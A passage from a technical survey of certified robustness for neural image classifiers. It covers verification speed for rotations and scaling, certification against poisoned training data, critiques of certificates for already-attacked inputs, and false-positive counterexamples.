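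The table covers the first 100 test images of each dataset. Times are per image.

| Dataset and change | Standard | Certified, DeepG | Certified, Super-DeepG | Time, DeepG | Time, Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 98% | 98% | 98% | 211 s | 0.40 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 74% | 65% | 65% | 2,390 s | 7.6 s |
| MNIST, scaling | 100% | 98% | 99% | 4.3 s | 0.16 s |
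| CIFAR-10, scaling | 79% | 69% | 75% | 248 s | 0.83 s |

Part of the speedup comes from hardware, since DeepG can't use a graphics processor. On TinyImageNet, Super-DeepG certified 18% of the images for rotations of up to 5°, on a network with no special training for rotation.

The comparison with FGV, a very fast method based on plain intervals, resembles earlier results for pixel changes. On a CIFAR-10 network trained for FGV, both methods certified 63% of the images for rotations of up to 10°, in about one second each. On the network in the table, FGV certified at most 23%, even when the rotation range was split into pieces of two millionths of a degree.

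### Poisoned training data

Intervals can also describe a network's weights, to certify it against an attacker who alters some of the training data. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) starts every weight at a known value and, at each training step, computes an interval for its gradient that allows for up to n altered examples. If a weight is 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1 and the gradient lies between 0.8 and 1.2, the next value lies between 0.38 and 0.42. A prediction is certified if it is the same for all weights within the final intervals. The certificate holds only if the attacker can't influence the starting weights, the order of the data or the training settings. The intervals are often loose, because the method picks the worst n examples separately for each weight. On MNIST with flipped labels, a method that trains 3,000 separate networks gave stronger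 guarantees in every test, but took about 20 hours instead of a few seconds.

### A certificate for an attacked input

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. Their main objection is that a deployed verifier has access only to the input it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. Suppose the original image is at 0 on a line and the network's decision boundary is at 0.3. An attacker moves the image to 0.5, where the network predicts the wrong class. If no other boundary is nearby, the verifier can correctly certify this wrong prediction for any radius below 0.2. The user therefore can't tell from a certificate whether the input is clean.

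The objection is correct, but it matters less if the attacker's changes have a known limit. In the example, the attacker moved the image by 0.5, much further than the certified radius. If attackers can move an input by at most ε, and the received input has a certificate for radius ε, the original lies inside the certified ball and gets the same prediction, so the attacker cannot have changed the result. Cullen and colleagues accept this, and add that the prediction may still be wrong. In that case, the network would also have misclassified the original.

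A system could use certificates by answering only when it has one for radius ε and abstaining otherwise. Cullen and colleagues describe a similar rule for Lipschitz-constrained networks, in which any two inputs within ε of each other get the same class unless the network abstains on one of them. An attacker can still force the system to abstain. With ε = 0.2, the original image in the example gets an answer, but moving it 0.2 toward the decision boundary leaves it only 0.1 away, too close for a certificate. To guarantee an answer for every altered version within ε, the original needs a certificate for radius 2ε.

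Cullen and colleagues also warn that attackers can use certificates to learn which changes are too small to work. They recommend giving certificates only to trusted users. This restriction should help most against attackers who can't run a verifier on the network themselves.

### Attacks outside the stated set

Even a certificate for a clean, correctly classified image covers only the changes it specifies. Cullen and colleagues note that an attacker can switch to another norm or rotate the image. The certificate is still true, but it doesn't apply to these attacks.

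One response is to choose a set of allowed changes that matches the expected threat, as the work on synonyms, rotations and poisoned data does. Each new set needs its own bounds, and often its own training. A certificate also covers only the kinds of attack its designers specified. Jia and colleagues' certificates, for example, don't cover inserted or deleted words.

Cullen and colleagues agree that partial protection still improves security, but they worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other defences. They support this mainly by analogy with research on privacy guarantees and document no cases of users misled by certificates. Stating the norm, the radius and the excluded attacks alongside each certificate would address much of this concern.

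### Violations that an expert would accept

The opposite complaint is that the usual definition of robustness is too strict. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues show a handwritten 0 that also resembles a 6 after a small change. The verifier α,β-CROWN reports a violation because the network's answer changes to 6, but a person might accept either label.

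Afzal and colleagues estimated how often this happens by letting groups of 9 or 13 other networks vote on acceptable labels. They report that 6.9% of the counterexamples on MNIST and 1.95% on CIFAR-10 were acceptable by this vote. Those rates match only one network and radius per dataset, and their full counts give 5.7% on MNIST and 3.4% on CIFAR-10. They also checked one network per dataset by hand and found higher rates than the vote had given for the same networks. By their counts, 79 of 695 counterexamples were acceptable on MNIST (11.4%, although they report 12.86%) and 35 of 615 on CIFAR-10 (5.7%).

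One proposal is a looser property that allows any label that is acceptable for the original image according to the other networks. On the MNIST network checked by hand, this reduced the share of acceptable counterexamples to 3.2% but raised certified accuracy only slightly, from 294 to 307 verified images out of about 1,000. Existing certificates remain valid under the looser property if the original label is acceptable, because they guarantee that the prediction does not change.

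### Uses that survive

The objection about attacked inputs does not affect certified accuracy on a test set, because evaluators know that the images are clean. Developers can still use certified accuracy to compare networks before deployment, for the kinds of change the certificates cover.

In a deployed system, a certificate can rule out a bounded attack as the cause of a prediction, if the limit on the attacker is realistic. Cullen and colleagues consider a missing certificate the only reliable, actionable signal at present, and it could prompt a person to check the prediction. Such warnings would be frequent with current networks. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, AD-CERT's network lacks a certificate for a third of the CIFAR-10 images it classifies correctly.

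Users could also rank inputs by certified radius and check those with the smallest radii first, because attacked inputs may tend to lie close to a decision boundary. Cullen and colleagues stress that this is a heuristic with no theory behind it. An attacker who can make larger changes can move an input far enough past the boundary to give it a large certificate.
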